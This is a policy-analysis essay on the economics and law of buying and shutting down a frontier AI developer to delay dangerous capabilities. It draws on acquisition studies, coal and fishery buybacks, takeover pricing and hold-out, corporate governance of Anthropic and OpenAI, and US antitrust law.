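Corradi relies on research for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2025) covers companies in 60 countries from 2001 to 2021. Start-ups were highly innovative before they were bought and worked on technology close to the buyer's. After the sale they patented less, and the buyer's patenting did not rise enough to make up for it. Alezra and Berquier (2024), in *Being acquired and innovation*, also found that innovation often declined in companies after they were bought.

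Some of this decline may only reflect a change in whose name is on the patents, because a start-up's engineers may file under the buyer's name after a large firm acquires it. The resulting increase in the buyer's patents could be very hard to detect, so this may be happening even though the OECD found that buyers' patenting does not rise. If a start-up that files four patents a year joins a firm that files 2,000, filing all four under the buyer's name would raise the buyer's total by 0.2%.

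*The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) found that inventors became less productive after an acquisition, and that the decline was worse among those who stayed with the buyer. This is consistent with large firms slowing good researchers down, though biotechnology differs from software in many ways.

Intended shelving and neglect should look different in the data. A buyer who intends to shelve a project has no reason to wait, and drug projects ended by buyers with overlapping products mostly stopped at once. Neglect should set in gradually and affect technologies whether or not they compete with the buyer's own. The technology studies don't fully match either pattern. The buyer's use of a patent rises before it falls, which doesn't look like deliberate shelving. But the fall seems to be concentrated in the buyer's core fields, which bureaucratic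 neglect alone would not explain.

Most of these buyers probably wanted the technology, but some probably lost their reason to develop it once the competitor was gone. Berger and colleagues say the drop in patenting raises concerns about anti-competitive motives. Ederer and colleagues conclude that most purchases combined complementary strengths, though they accept that individual killer acquisitions may exist. The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. A start-up's team can produce fewer new inventions while other companies make more use of its old ones.

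For a buyer concerned with safety, the motive matters less than whether other companies develop the same technology in the meantime. The patent evidence suggests they often do.

### Google's chatbots

The best-known case of an AI company holding back its own technology didn't involve a purchase. In 2017, a team working mainly at Google published the transformer, the model design behind almost all of today's large language models. Anyone could use it, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year.

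Google also built conversational models early. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, but did not release a public demonstration, citing the difficulty of making such a model safe and unbiased. In May 2021 it announced a successor, LaMDA, and again kept it from the general public. Google had commercial reasons for caution as well, since a chatbot that confidently gave wrong answers could have damaged its search business. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety concerns, protecting search and the slowness of a very large company each contributed to the delay.

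Two of the leading researchers left Google in 2021 without waiting for it to release a chatbot. Daniel De Freitas, who had led work on Meena, and Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, founded Character.AI. The company opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google opened its competing chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, and first ran it on a version of LaMDA. By the end of 2023, all eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google, and most had started companies. Google brought Shazeer and De Freitas back in 2024 through a deal that also licensed Character.AI's technology.

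Google's caution may have delayed public access to a capable chatbot, possibly by more than two years, but it did much less to delay the capability itself. Google kept training better models in private, and OpenAI kept training its own with a method Google had published. A new owner who kept a developer's models unreleased but let research and publication continue would probably get a similar result.

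Google's restraint also ended once a competitor released a popular product. A philanthropic owner might wait longer because it would have no search business to defend. But Google owned the models, employed the researchers and had a stated safety reason to wait, and it still could not stop the leading researchers from building the same kind of product elsewhere.

### How far this applies to a frontier developer

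The companies in these studies were mostly small. Bottan and Gautier also found that, of the 347 companies the five giants bought between 2015 and July 2025, more than two-thirds had 50 employees or fewer. The median company was five years old. Closing the only product of a company that size costs the buyer little, but closing Anthropic would cost a commercial buyer far more, so the 82% discontinuation rate is almost no help in predicting what such a buyer would do.

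The little evidence on larger deals suggests that products continue after the purchase. De Barsy and Gautier mention a review of the larger digital mergers that the European Commission had investigated, and that review found no discontinued products. Ederer and colleagues excluded large purchases of companies with extensive patent portfolios, so their results do not cover anything like a frontier developer either.

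Patents are also a poor record of frontier AI. Most of the start-ups in the study had none. Only 17% of Facebook's targets and 24% of Google's held a patent, compared with 70% of Qualcomm's. Methods that frontier developers keep secret produce no patent citations. Secrecy could make shelving more effective than the patent studies suggest, because competitors cannot read unpublished methods. It could also hide how much the technology spreads, since an engineer who takes a secret training method to a new employer has good reason not to say where it came from.

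The buyers' motive matters too. Every buyer in these studies hoped to profit from the technology it bought, and such a firm will not try very hard to stop it. An owner who ordered the researchers to stop could presumably prevent a burst of development like the 18-month one that followed the giants' purchases. None of these studies includes an owner who tried, so we don't know from them how well it would work.

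The buyer's work on an acquired technology sped up at first and slowed only after about a year and a half. This is a reason not to rely on an ordinary commercial buyer to neglect the technology. If the leading AI developers are only months apart, the early burst of work could bring a dangerous capability forward before the slowdown began.

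## What happened when things were bought for the public good and left unused?

Governments and conservationists have bought fishing boats, pollution permits and drilling rights to leave them unused. The purchases worked best where the law stopped anyone from replacing what the buyer had retired. No such law would stop others from replacing an AI developer that was bought and shelved, although the chips it runs on are harder to replace than the company.

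### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Most climate policies try to make people burn less fuel. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) argues that a group of countries worried about the climate would do better to buy other countries' fossil-fuel deposits and leave them unused.

Harstad wanted to solve the problem that the rest of the world reacts to what the group does. If the group burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more, and if it mines less, the price rises and they mine more. Economists call this carbon leakage, and measure it as the others' increase divided by the group's reduction. Most of the estimates Harstad cites lie between 5% and 25%. One goes up to 130%, because it accounts for firms entering and leaving the market over the long term. At that rate the policy would increase the world's emissions.

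Here is an example with invented numbers. The group and the rest of the world are the same size and own similar coal. On each side, the cheapest coal costs almost nothing to mine, and the cost rises steadily to $40 for the 40-millionth tonne and $60 for the 60-millionth. At a price of $50, each side mines and burns 50 million tonnes. Each side burns a million tonnes less for every dollar the price rises, and every tonne burnt does the group $20 of harm.

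| What the group does | Price | Group burns (million tonnes) | Others burn (million tonnes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Burns 6 million tonnes less | $48 | 44 | 52 | 96 |
| Mines 6 million tonnes less | $52 | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| Buys the others' deposits that cost $40 to $60, and mines only its own that cost under $40 | $60 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

When the group burns or mines 6 million tonnes less, the others add 2 million, offsetting a third of the cut. After the purchase, the others can't do this, because they were already mining their remaining deposits that cost less than $40, and the rest cost more than $60 and aren't worth opening.

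The group has to buy the deposits that cost $50 to $60 a tonne to mine, even though nobody mines them now, because the higher price would make them profitable. If it left them out, the price would settle at about $57 and the others would mine nearly 7 million tonnes from them. The purchases are still worthwhile for the group because, even at $60, the best of these deposits earns its owner only $20 a tonne, which is no more than the harm from burning that tonne.

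Harstad proves that in an idealised market this trade produces the best outcome for the world as a whole, including the countries that never join the group. The proof does not show that real countries would behave this way, or settle who would pay. In a simple version with identical countries, Harstad finds that only three would join a climate group that could not buy deposits. If the group could buy them but had to compensate whole countries, only two would join. If it had to compensate only the mining firms, every country might join, provided demand for fuel responded much less to price than supply did.

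The plan depends on people being able to count, own and guard deposits. Harstad admits that it is weaker if countries can look for new deposits, since the higher price encourages them to do so. They may also invest too much in cheaper mining, or sell a deposit and then nationalise it.

Two tests for other purchases follow from this: whether anyone can make or find more of the thing bought, and whether something caps the total. American oil leases add a third, which is whether the law requires the owner to use what it has bought.

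### Fishing boats

When there are too many boats for the fish, governments sometimes pay owners to leave. The best evaluation of these buybacks is GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000), which compares three American programmes. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits government spending for Congress.)

Between 1995 and 1998 the federal government bought 79 New England fishing boats for $24.4 million. The boats had accounted for 19% of the total catch of cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling fish. The buyback retired 79 of 1,763 permits. The government was not issuing new permits, but it had already issued far more than fishermen were using, and hundreds of the remaining holders caught little or nothing.

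Sixty-two previously idle boats then started fishing. Based on their size and engine power, they could have replaced more than two-thirds of the capacity the government had bought, but by 1998 their catch was only about 10% of what the retired boats had landed. Sellers who came back with other boats had added another 5%. So about 85% of the cut was still in place, though two years is a short period to judge by, and limits on fishing days probably kept the newcomers' catch down.

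The sellers mostly stayed in fishing. GAO interviewed 54 of the 73, and 26 were still catching the same kinds of fish. Twelve had bought another boat with the government's money. Nine now fished mainly for lobster, which was also overfished in much of the area. Owners who never sold can also undo a buyback by fitting bigger engines or better gear, which the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* calls "capital stuffing".

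The Bering Sea programme, off Alaska, went better. In 1998 Congress had the government buy 9 of the 30 factory trawlers catching pollock, for $90.2 million. The same law barred new factory trawlers except as replacements for existing ones. Eight of the nine were scrapped, and the law permanently banned the ninth from American fisheries. The capacity did not return, and the owners of the other 21 trawlers formed a cooperative with a guaranteed share of the fish. Since they no longer had to race each other, they chose to idle four more.

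But the cooperative still caught its full allocation in 1999, with 13 fewer trawlers than the fleet had before. The limit on the catch protected the fish, while the buyback mainly removed surplus boats. A buyer of AI developers could make the same mistake if it judged its success by the number of companies it had closed, while the remaining ones had enough staff and chips to do the same work.

In Washington State, government bought 827 salmon permits for about $14 million. Fishing capacity did not come back there either, but GAO attributes much of this to a 40% fall in the salmon catch and weak demand. At least 229 sellers kept fishing in Oregon or Alaska. In Oregon their salmon catch rose by more than 70% between 1994 and 1998, and in Alaska they more than tripled their catch of other fish.

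Fishery buybacks do offer one useful idea, which is to have the remaining fleet pay most of the cost. Of the $90.2 million for the Bering Sea trawlers, $75 million was a federal loan to pollock fishermen. *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (2017) describes a similar buyback on the Pacific coast in 2003, which retired 91 boats using $10 million of public money and a $36 million loan that the remaining fleet would repay through fees over 30 years. When a drug company buys and kills a project, competitors that gain from this can leave the buyer to pay for it. A government could prevent this in AI by charging the remaining developers, but a private buyer would have no power to do so.

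### Pollution permits and oil leases

Pollution permits are best suited to being bought and left unused. In 1968 the economist John Dales suggested that governments issue a fixed number of rights to pollute and sell them. A factory has to hand in a permit for each tonne it emits, but buyers don't have to use their permits. Anyone who buys a permit and cancels it therefore prevents a tonne of pollution, and other factories cannot make up the difference because only the government can issue more permits.

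Even under a cap, the effect of buying permits depends on the cap's rules. The European Union's carbon market automatically cancels some permits when too many are left over. A campaigner who buys and cancels a permit shrinks that surplus, so the EU may later cancel fewer itself. In that case, part of the purchase only replaces a cancellation that would have happened anyway.

Oil leases on American public land fail the third test. In February 2016 the writer Terry Tempest Williams and her husband bought leases on 1,120 acres of Utah for $1,680, according to KSJD's *BLM Denies Energy Leases to Author Terry Tempest Williams* (2016). They wanted to keep the oil in the ground. That October the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that had auctioned the leases, refused to issue them and refunded the money. A spokeswoman quoted by the Associated Press (2016) cited published remarks in which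 Williams showed no intention of drilling.

The couple appealed. Their lawyer argued that oil companies also leave leases idle, and KUER's *Terry Tempest Williams, Husband Continue Climate Fight* mentions a Wilderness Society count of roughly 6,000 undeveloped leases covering 20 million acres. Williams's mistake seems to have been saying publicly that theirs would stay idle. The leases require "diligent development", which the agency does not define precisely. The Regulatory Review's *The Perils of Use-It-or-Lose-It Public Lands Policy* (2021) describes similar rules for grazing and timber. A rancher who doesn't graze livestock on the land can lose the permit to someone who will.

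Where the government has authorised such buyouts, in Wyoming and Colorado, conservation and recreation groups have paid more than $150 an acre, whereas leases in Utah often sell for $1 or $2. So some groups will pay substantial sums to leave land alone when the law permits it. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management went further and created leases for restoring land, but its *Rescission of Conservation and Landscape Health Rule* (2026) abolished them from 11 June 2026. The agency now holds that the law allows it to let outsiders only use, occupy and develop public land, and that conservation is not a use.

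If Williams had kept the leases, the effect on the climate would have been tiny. The government could have leased other land, and nothing capped the world's oil production.

### Applying the tests to an AI developer

| Part | Can anyone make more? | Is the total capped? | Must the owner use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes, with enough money, staff and chips | No | No |
| Model weights | Yes, by copying them or training a similar model | No | No |
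| Staff | Yes, but expertise takes years to build | No | Nobody can own them |
| Chips | Yes, but only a few factories can make the best ones | No | No |

An AI buyer would have one advantage over Williams because no general rule obliges a company to train or release models, though that could change. Harstad's worry that a country might sell a deposit and then take it back also applies to any government that sees AI as a race it must win.

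An AI developer does worse than the New England boats on the other two tests. The government there had stopped issuing permits, whereas anyone with enough money can start an AI company. Smaller developers resemble the idle boats, because they already have staff and chips and could expand once a large competitor closed. A developer's founders and early employees could also put their large share of the price into a new company, much as some fishermen bought new boats. A buyer could ask them to sign contracts against this.

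The AI buyer also can't keep costs down the way Harstad's plan does. Climate damage depends on the total amount of fuel burnt, so the group can buy the deposits that earn their owners least. But a dangerous capability arrives as soon as one developer reaches it. Buying and closing a struggling developer would cost less but probably wouldn't delay the capability, so the buyer has to buy the leaders, whose owners expect to earn the most.

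### Knowledge and chips

One objection to this comparison is that people can copy knowledge. A buyer who owns a tonne of coal and guards it stops anyone from burning it. Buying one company's copy of a training method doesn't stop competitors who already know the method from using it, and others may work it out themselves.

I think this objection is right about weights and methods.

It is weaker for chips, because a chip can't train anything while it is unused and can't be copied like a file. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A new factory takes years to build, so for those years chip manufacturing capacity is fairly close to fixed, like a deposit in the ground.

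The equivalent of Harstad's deposits is the capacity to make chips, meaning the factories, the machines inside them or a long-term claim on their output. Grace's suggestion of buying up compute might imply stockpiling finished chips, but that would be like buying mined coal and burying it. The price would rise, and the producers would use the money to expand. Governments that regard chipmaking capacity as a strategic asset are unlikely to let anyone buy it and shut it down.

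Even if they did, higher chip prices would encourage other firms to build factories and encourage developers to find methods that need less compute. Harstad found the same weaknesses in the coal plan, where a higher price leads to more exploration and cheaper mining. But these effects would take time to appear, and a purchase meant to delay dangerous capabilities doesn't have to work forever.

A legal cap would make purchases much more effective. If governments limited the total compute developers could use for training and divided it into tradable shares, a philanthropist could buy shares and cancel them, as with pollution permits. Purchases might also make a limit easier to agree on. Fisheries officials told GAO that buying out nine Bering Sea trawlers had made it easier to form the cooperative, because fewer vessels remained. Buying out one or two AI developers could likewise leave fewer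 companies to bring into an agreement, as long as new ones could not take their place.

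## What would control of a leading developer cost, and would its owners sell?

Buying all of Anthropic would have cost about $2.8 trillion in early December 2026. Adding OpenAI would have brought the total to about $4.4 trillion, far more than any philanthropist has. Even a buyer with the money might fail, because most of the owners who would be paid have little say over whether the company is for sale.

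### The price of the shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public for $83 each in November 2026. The shares closed the first day 17% higher, at about $97, and the Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) put the price in early December about 45% above the offer. At that price, about $120 a share, the company would be worth about $2.2 trillion.

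A buyer who wants every share has to offer more than the market price to persuade owners who think it is too low, and takeover premiums of 20% to 40% are common. At a 30% premium, Anthropic would cost roughly $2.8 trillion, though the share price moves too quickly for a precise figure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on the second day of trading, and the company's value rose by more than $550 billion over the next two weeks.

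OpenAI has no market price yet. Its latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), and the same premium would raise that to $1.6 trillion. In September OpenAI wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

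Google's parent, Alphabet, owns all of Google DeepMind, so the division has no market price and only Alphabet can sell it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes, so nobody can force a sale by buying shares on the market. Google also uses DeepMind's models in its search engine and cloud business, and selling the division would damage both. The AI divisions of Meta and SpaceX are in much the same position, since Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and Elon Musk controls most of them at SpaceX.

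Some of the money paid for Anthropic would go to its competitors. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. If Anthropic sold for $2.8 trillion, Google would receive about $380 billion, which it could spend on training its own models.

Developers used to be much cheaper. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023. But an early buyer would have had to guess which companies would later lead the field, and in 2014 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

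### Why closing costs more than owning

An ordinary buyer who pays $2.8 trillion for Anthropic gets a company that the market values at $2.2 trillion. If the purchase turns out to be a mistake, the buyer can resell the company and may lose little more than the premium of about $650 billion. A buyer who closes Anthropic can recover only the value of its remaining assets.

A buyer who shut Anthropic down would be left mainly with its cash. Anthropic had $131 billion before it listed its shares, by Mowshowitz's count, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion of the money raised in the listing. Subtracting both amounts lowers the cost of buying and closing the company to about $2.6 trillion, provided someone else takes over its compute contracts.

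If nobody does, the buyer could let Anthropic go bankrupt, since shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts. But Anthropic's assets, including the model weights and research records, would then be sold to pay the suppliers, and other AI developers would probably bid the most for them. To prevent this, the buyer would have to pay the suppliers itself, which could bring the total to about $3.5 trillion. The contracts come to roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

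A buyer who planned to close Anthropic could borrow little of the price. When Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, banks lent about $13 billion, which Twitter had to repay from its own income. A closed Anthropic would have no income, so banks would not lend against it and investors who want a return would not contribute. The buyer would therefore need nearly the whole price in cash and couldn't expect to get it back.

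Closing OpenAI would at least end its losses. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, put its annualised revenue at $50 billion and its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. At that rate, an owner who kept OpenAI running would lose more than $50 billion a year. Throttling would save some of this money by cutting training costs, but it would also drive customers away.

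The Gates Foundation, one of the largest charities in the world, had about $77 billion at the end of 2024. Anthropic would cost more than 36 times as much. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024, according to the annual report *Giving USA*, so the purchase would take all their giving for nearly five years.

Some of the largest new sources of charitable money are AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each and have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. The company has also put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. At $120 a share, the pledges and the fund come to about $260 billion. A charity could use this money to buy part of OpenAI, but only while Anthropic's shares kept their value, so slowing one developer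 would depend on the success of another. The shares could not pay for closing Anthropic, although a charity that already held them would not have to buy them.

A large government could afford the purchase. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, and it could borrow the $2.8 trillion because taxpayers, rather than Anthropic's customers, would repay the loan.

### Why the last owner asks for the most

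Closing one developer sends its customers to the others, which makes the others more valuable. This is what causes hold-out.

*Losses from Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) works out part of the problem. In its simplest model, identical firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. With *n* firms, each firm's profit is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)².

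Suppose there are five AI developers, each expecting to earn $100 billion over its lifetime. If there were only three, each would expect $225 billion. If three of the five merged into one, the merged company would earn $225 billion, which is less than the $300 billion the three would have earned separately. The two developers that stayed out would each gain $125 billion without paying anything. In this model, a merger that includes fewer than 80% of the firms always reduces the merging firms' combined earnings.

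Suppose a philanthropist wants to buy and close some of the five companies. Each owner compares the offer with what its company would earn if it alone refused to sell and the buyer closed all the other targets.

| Developers the buyer wants to close | What one owner could earn by refusing | Total price | What they were worth before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
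| 2 | $144 billion | $288 billion | $200 billion |
| 3 | $225 billion | $675 billion | $300 billion |
| 4 | $400 billion | $1,600 billion | $400 billion |
| 5 | $900 billion | $4,500 billion | $500 billion |

To close all five companies, the buyer has to offer each owner $900 billion, because any one of the companies could become the sole survivor. The total is nine times what the five were worth at the start.

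*The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (Kamien and Zang, 1990) models a game in which owners name asking prices and bid for each other's firms. It finds that in an industry with more than a few firms, one owner can't end up with all of them, even if no competition law forbids it and no new firms appear, because each owner would rather let the others sell.

Hold-out would probably raise prices less in AI than in the bottom row of the table, because the developers are not identical and a developer left unbought would still face new companies, including some founded in the hope of a buyout. Google, Meta and SpaceX are unlikely to sell, so the realistic targets are Anthropic and OpenAI. In the example, buying two of the five developers costs 44% more than they were worth, which is above the 30% premium assumed earlier. Prices would rise even if no owner were stubborn, because investors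 who learned that someone was about to close OpenAI would immediately bid up Anthropic's shares.

A buyer can weaken hold-out by making each offer conditional on everyone else accepting. If one owner refuses, nobody sells, and that owner goes back to expecting $100 billion instead of $900 billion. Each owner should then accept anything above $100 billion. But this works only if the owners believe the buyer would walk away after one refusal. A buyer who fears a catastrophe would struggle to convince them, since closing four developers would seem much better than closing none.

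The buyer's plans could also help the developers raise money. Investors take less risk if they expect someone to buy them out when the technology starts to look dangerous, and the developers could spend the extra money on compute.

### Elon Musk's bid for OpenAI

The closest thing to a test came in February 2025, when investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started xAI, which joined the bid. He said OpenAI should return to being open-source and focused on safety. The investors did not propose to close it.

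At the time, OpenAI was planning to turn its commercial arm into a company that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit had to receive a fair price for giving up control, and a public offer of $97.4 billion made a lower price harder to justify. Two days after the bid, Musk's lawyers told a court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned the conversion. So the offer was at least partly a way to obstruct OpenAI's plans.

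Sam Altman turned down Musk's bid on social media the day it became public, and the board unanimously rejected it four days later. The chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale and that Musk was trying to disrupt a competitor. At an ordinary listed company, Musk could have asked shareholders to sell him their shares or elect a different board. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so the board's refusal was final.

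The price wasn't very tempting either. Less than two months after the bid, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, although this isn't an exact comparison because Musk's group was bidding only for what the nonprofit owned. A charity with no competing product might have seemed more trustworthy than Musk, but it would also have needed the board's approval.

### Who can agree to a sale now

OpenAI dropped its plan to end its nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). A buyer would therefore still need the Foundation's consent. State attorneys general, who require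 the Foundation to focus on safety, would probably want a say too.

A buyer who asked the Foundation to put safety ahead of the company's plans would mostly be appealing to the people who run the company. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, points out that Altman selected the company's current board and that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on it.

A sale of Anthropic would need approval from its board and then, under Delaware law, from holders of a majority of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders hold a special share with a narrow majority of the general vote, which lets them elect the other three. Either the trust or the co-founders could probably stop a sale, and together they could approve one that most public shareholders opposed.

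A high price would influence Anthropic's trustees and founders less than it would most owners. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they would gain nothing from a sale. The founders would gain, but they own only about 9% of the shares and have promised to give most of them away. The buyer would have to persuade both groups that closing Anthropic was right, and if it could, they might also agree to slow down without a sale. The purchase would still help by compensating the other shareholders, who might otherwise sue or try to replace the management.

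Anthropic's directors could probably justify taking a lower offer from a buyer they trusted. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell it for cash, they must seek the best price. Anthropic's directors must instead balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose. But that purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and a shareholder could argue in court that closing the company contradicts it.

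Outside readers disagree about who could remove the trust. In June, Gioino described a paper in which Fried and Idan Reiter argued that a supermajority of investors could end it. For *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) read the company's charter in October and found no such power. Under the charter, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops suspected that any power shareholders have to dissolve the trust is in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz reads the later share-offering documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, a buyer would need the founders' help to overrule it.

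Waiting for the founders to leave would not make a hostile bid much easier. Their special share lapses after fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to deter hostile takeovers, because they prevent a new shareholder from replacing the whole board at one election. The trust also has a right to elect a majority of directors, with no expiry date.

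### What a smaller stake could stop

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, worth about $610 billion at the early December price. Their shares have no general vote, but Lichtenberg notes that they convert into voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Even then, a 28% stake could not block a vote, since the founders can outvote all the other shareholders. An outside shareholder could decide a vote only if most of the founders failed to agree, because the founders' special share then votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares.

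A buyer who wants to close a developer safely has to buy out every shareholder, even if each share has one vote and just over half of them would give control. The controlling shareholder of a Delaware company has legal duties to the minority shareholders, who could sue if the new owner deliberately made their shares worthless.

A contract could give an investor a veto for much less. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter had a similar provision, according to loops. For certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, the company needed approval from either 61% of its directors or the one director elected by a group of investors. Lenders can set conditions too. Google agreed to provide Anthropic with $20 billion of financing if it met certain terms, and a philanthropist could offer a loan that requires the borrower to limit its training runs.

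The developer would have to need the money, which makes OpenAI a more likely candidate than Anthropic, which has about $250 billion. OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion in December 2026, and Landymore cites a *Financial Times* report that it was struggling to complete the round. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion would buy about 1.6% of the company.

But a veto over training could make OpenAI fall behind, and the other shareholders would bear most of the loss. If they expected the veto to reduce the company's value by a tenth, they would be giving up about $125 billion for $20 billion of new investment. They would probably refuse unless they thought the investor would rarely use the veto, or OpenAI couldn't raise the money elsewhere. OpenAI could also spend the $20 billion on more compute, whereas money paid for existing shares would go to the shareholders who sold them. The investor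 could therefore speed up OpenAI in return for a veto too weak to slow it down.

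## Would competition law allow the purchase?

American competition law would probably stop a rival developer from buying Anthropic or OpenAI in order to close it. Several developers buying together would face more serious legal trouble, including lawsuits from their own customers. The federal government could buy one if Congress provided the money. It is less clear whether a philanthropist with no AI business could, because merger law mostly depends on overlap between buyer and target, and there would be none. No private buyer could rely on the defence that the purchase was for safety.

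### The American rules

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the buyer and the target in a large purchase must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, which share the enforcement of competition law, and normally wait 30 days before completing the deal. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Approves Revised HSR Filing Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026), the Act now covers every deal worth more than $535.5 million, and deals from $133.9 million if the parties are large enough. Drug companies seem to have kept some purchases just under the threshold, but a buyer could not do this with Anthropic, which would cost more than 5,000 times the higher figure.

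If an agency has doubts, it can send a "second request" for documents and data, which usually adds months. The buyer also has to hand over internal papers on how the deal would affect competition, so officials would probably learn of any plan to close the company. To block the deal, the agency asks a federal court for an injunction. The FTC used to bring some merger cases before its own judges but now goes only to federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. Buying young start-ups wouldn't entirely remove this risk, because the agencies have also challenged deals too small to require notification, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *new federal premerger filing thresholds set* (2026).

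The main test is section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914. It bans purchases of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024). Because of the word "may", the government can act on a likely loss of competition before it happens. The ban also covers buying "any part" of a company's shares, so buying a minority stake can violate it.

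The Sherman Act of 1890 is older and broader. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. Section 2 bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. Customers and competitors can also sue under these laws and collect three times any loss they prove.

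### A rival developer

The agencies measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. If five developers each had 20% of the market and one bought another, the index would rise from 2,000 to 2,800, so the agencies would presume that the merger was harmful.

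| What happens | Shares afterwards | Index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Five with 20% | 2,000 | – |
| A rival buys one developer and keeps its customers | One with 40%, three with 20% | 2,800 | +800 |
| A philanthropist buys one developer and keeps it running | Five with 20% | 2,000 | 0 |
| Either buyer closes the developer and its customers spread evenly | Four with 25% | 2,500 | +500 |

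The rival's purchase is far above the threshold. The rival could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the merger would cut costs or improve products, but a buyer who plans to shelve everything has no such benefits to show. *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (Kazimirov, 2025) quotes the law professor Herbert Hovenkamp making this point about killer acquisitions. Hovenkamp sees no economic difference between buying a competitor to close it and agreeing in a cartel to cut output.

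The buyer's lawyers would probably contest the market definition instead. As Kazimirov notes, a section 7 case requires the court to decide which products compete and where, which is difficult when the target is a start-up with hardly any sales. Defining the market would be easier with Anthropic, which has thousands of large customers who could testify about the alternatives they considered.

Courts also sometimes allow a company to buy a competitor that is about to fail. This could help someone buying OpenAI if OpenAI's losses became unmanageable, but the buyer would have to show that there was no other acceptable purchaser. It seems unlikely that the buyer could show this, because OpenAI's models and researchers are valuable to other technology companies.

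### Developers buying together

If several developers jointly bought Anthropic and closed it, they would also risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act. Hovenkamp says that paying a firm to shut down a plant would be illegal *per se*. The developers could reply that theirs was a real purchase, which courts normally judge more leniently. But they would have trouble naming a purpose other than removing a competitor.

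Even talk of slowing down together has led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the developers had agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, another OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

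The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people the slowdown would harm. These are still only allegations, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace of development.

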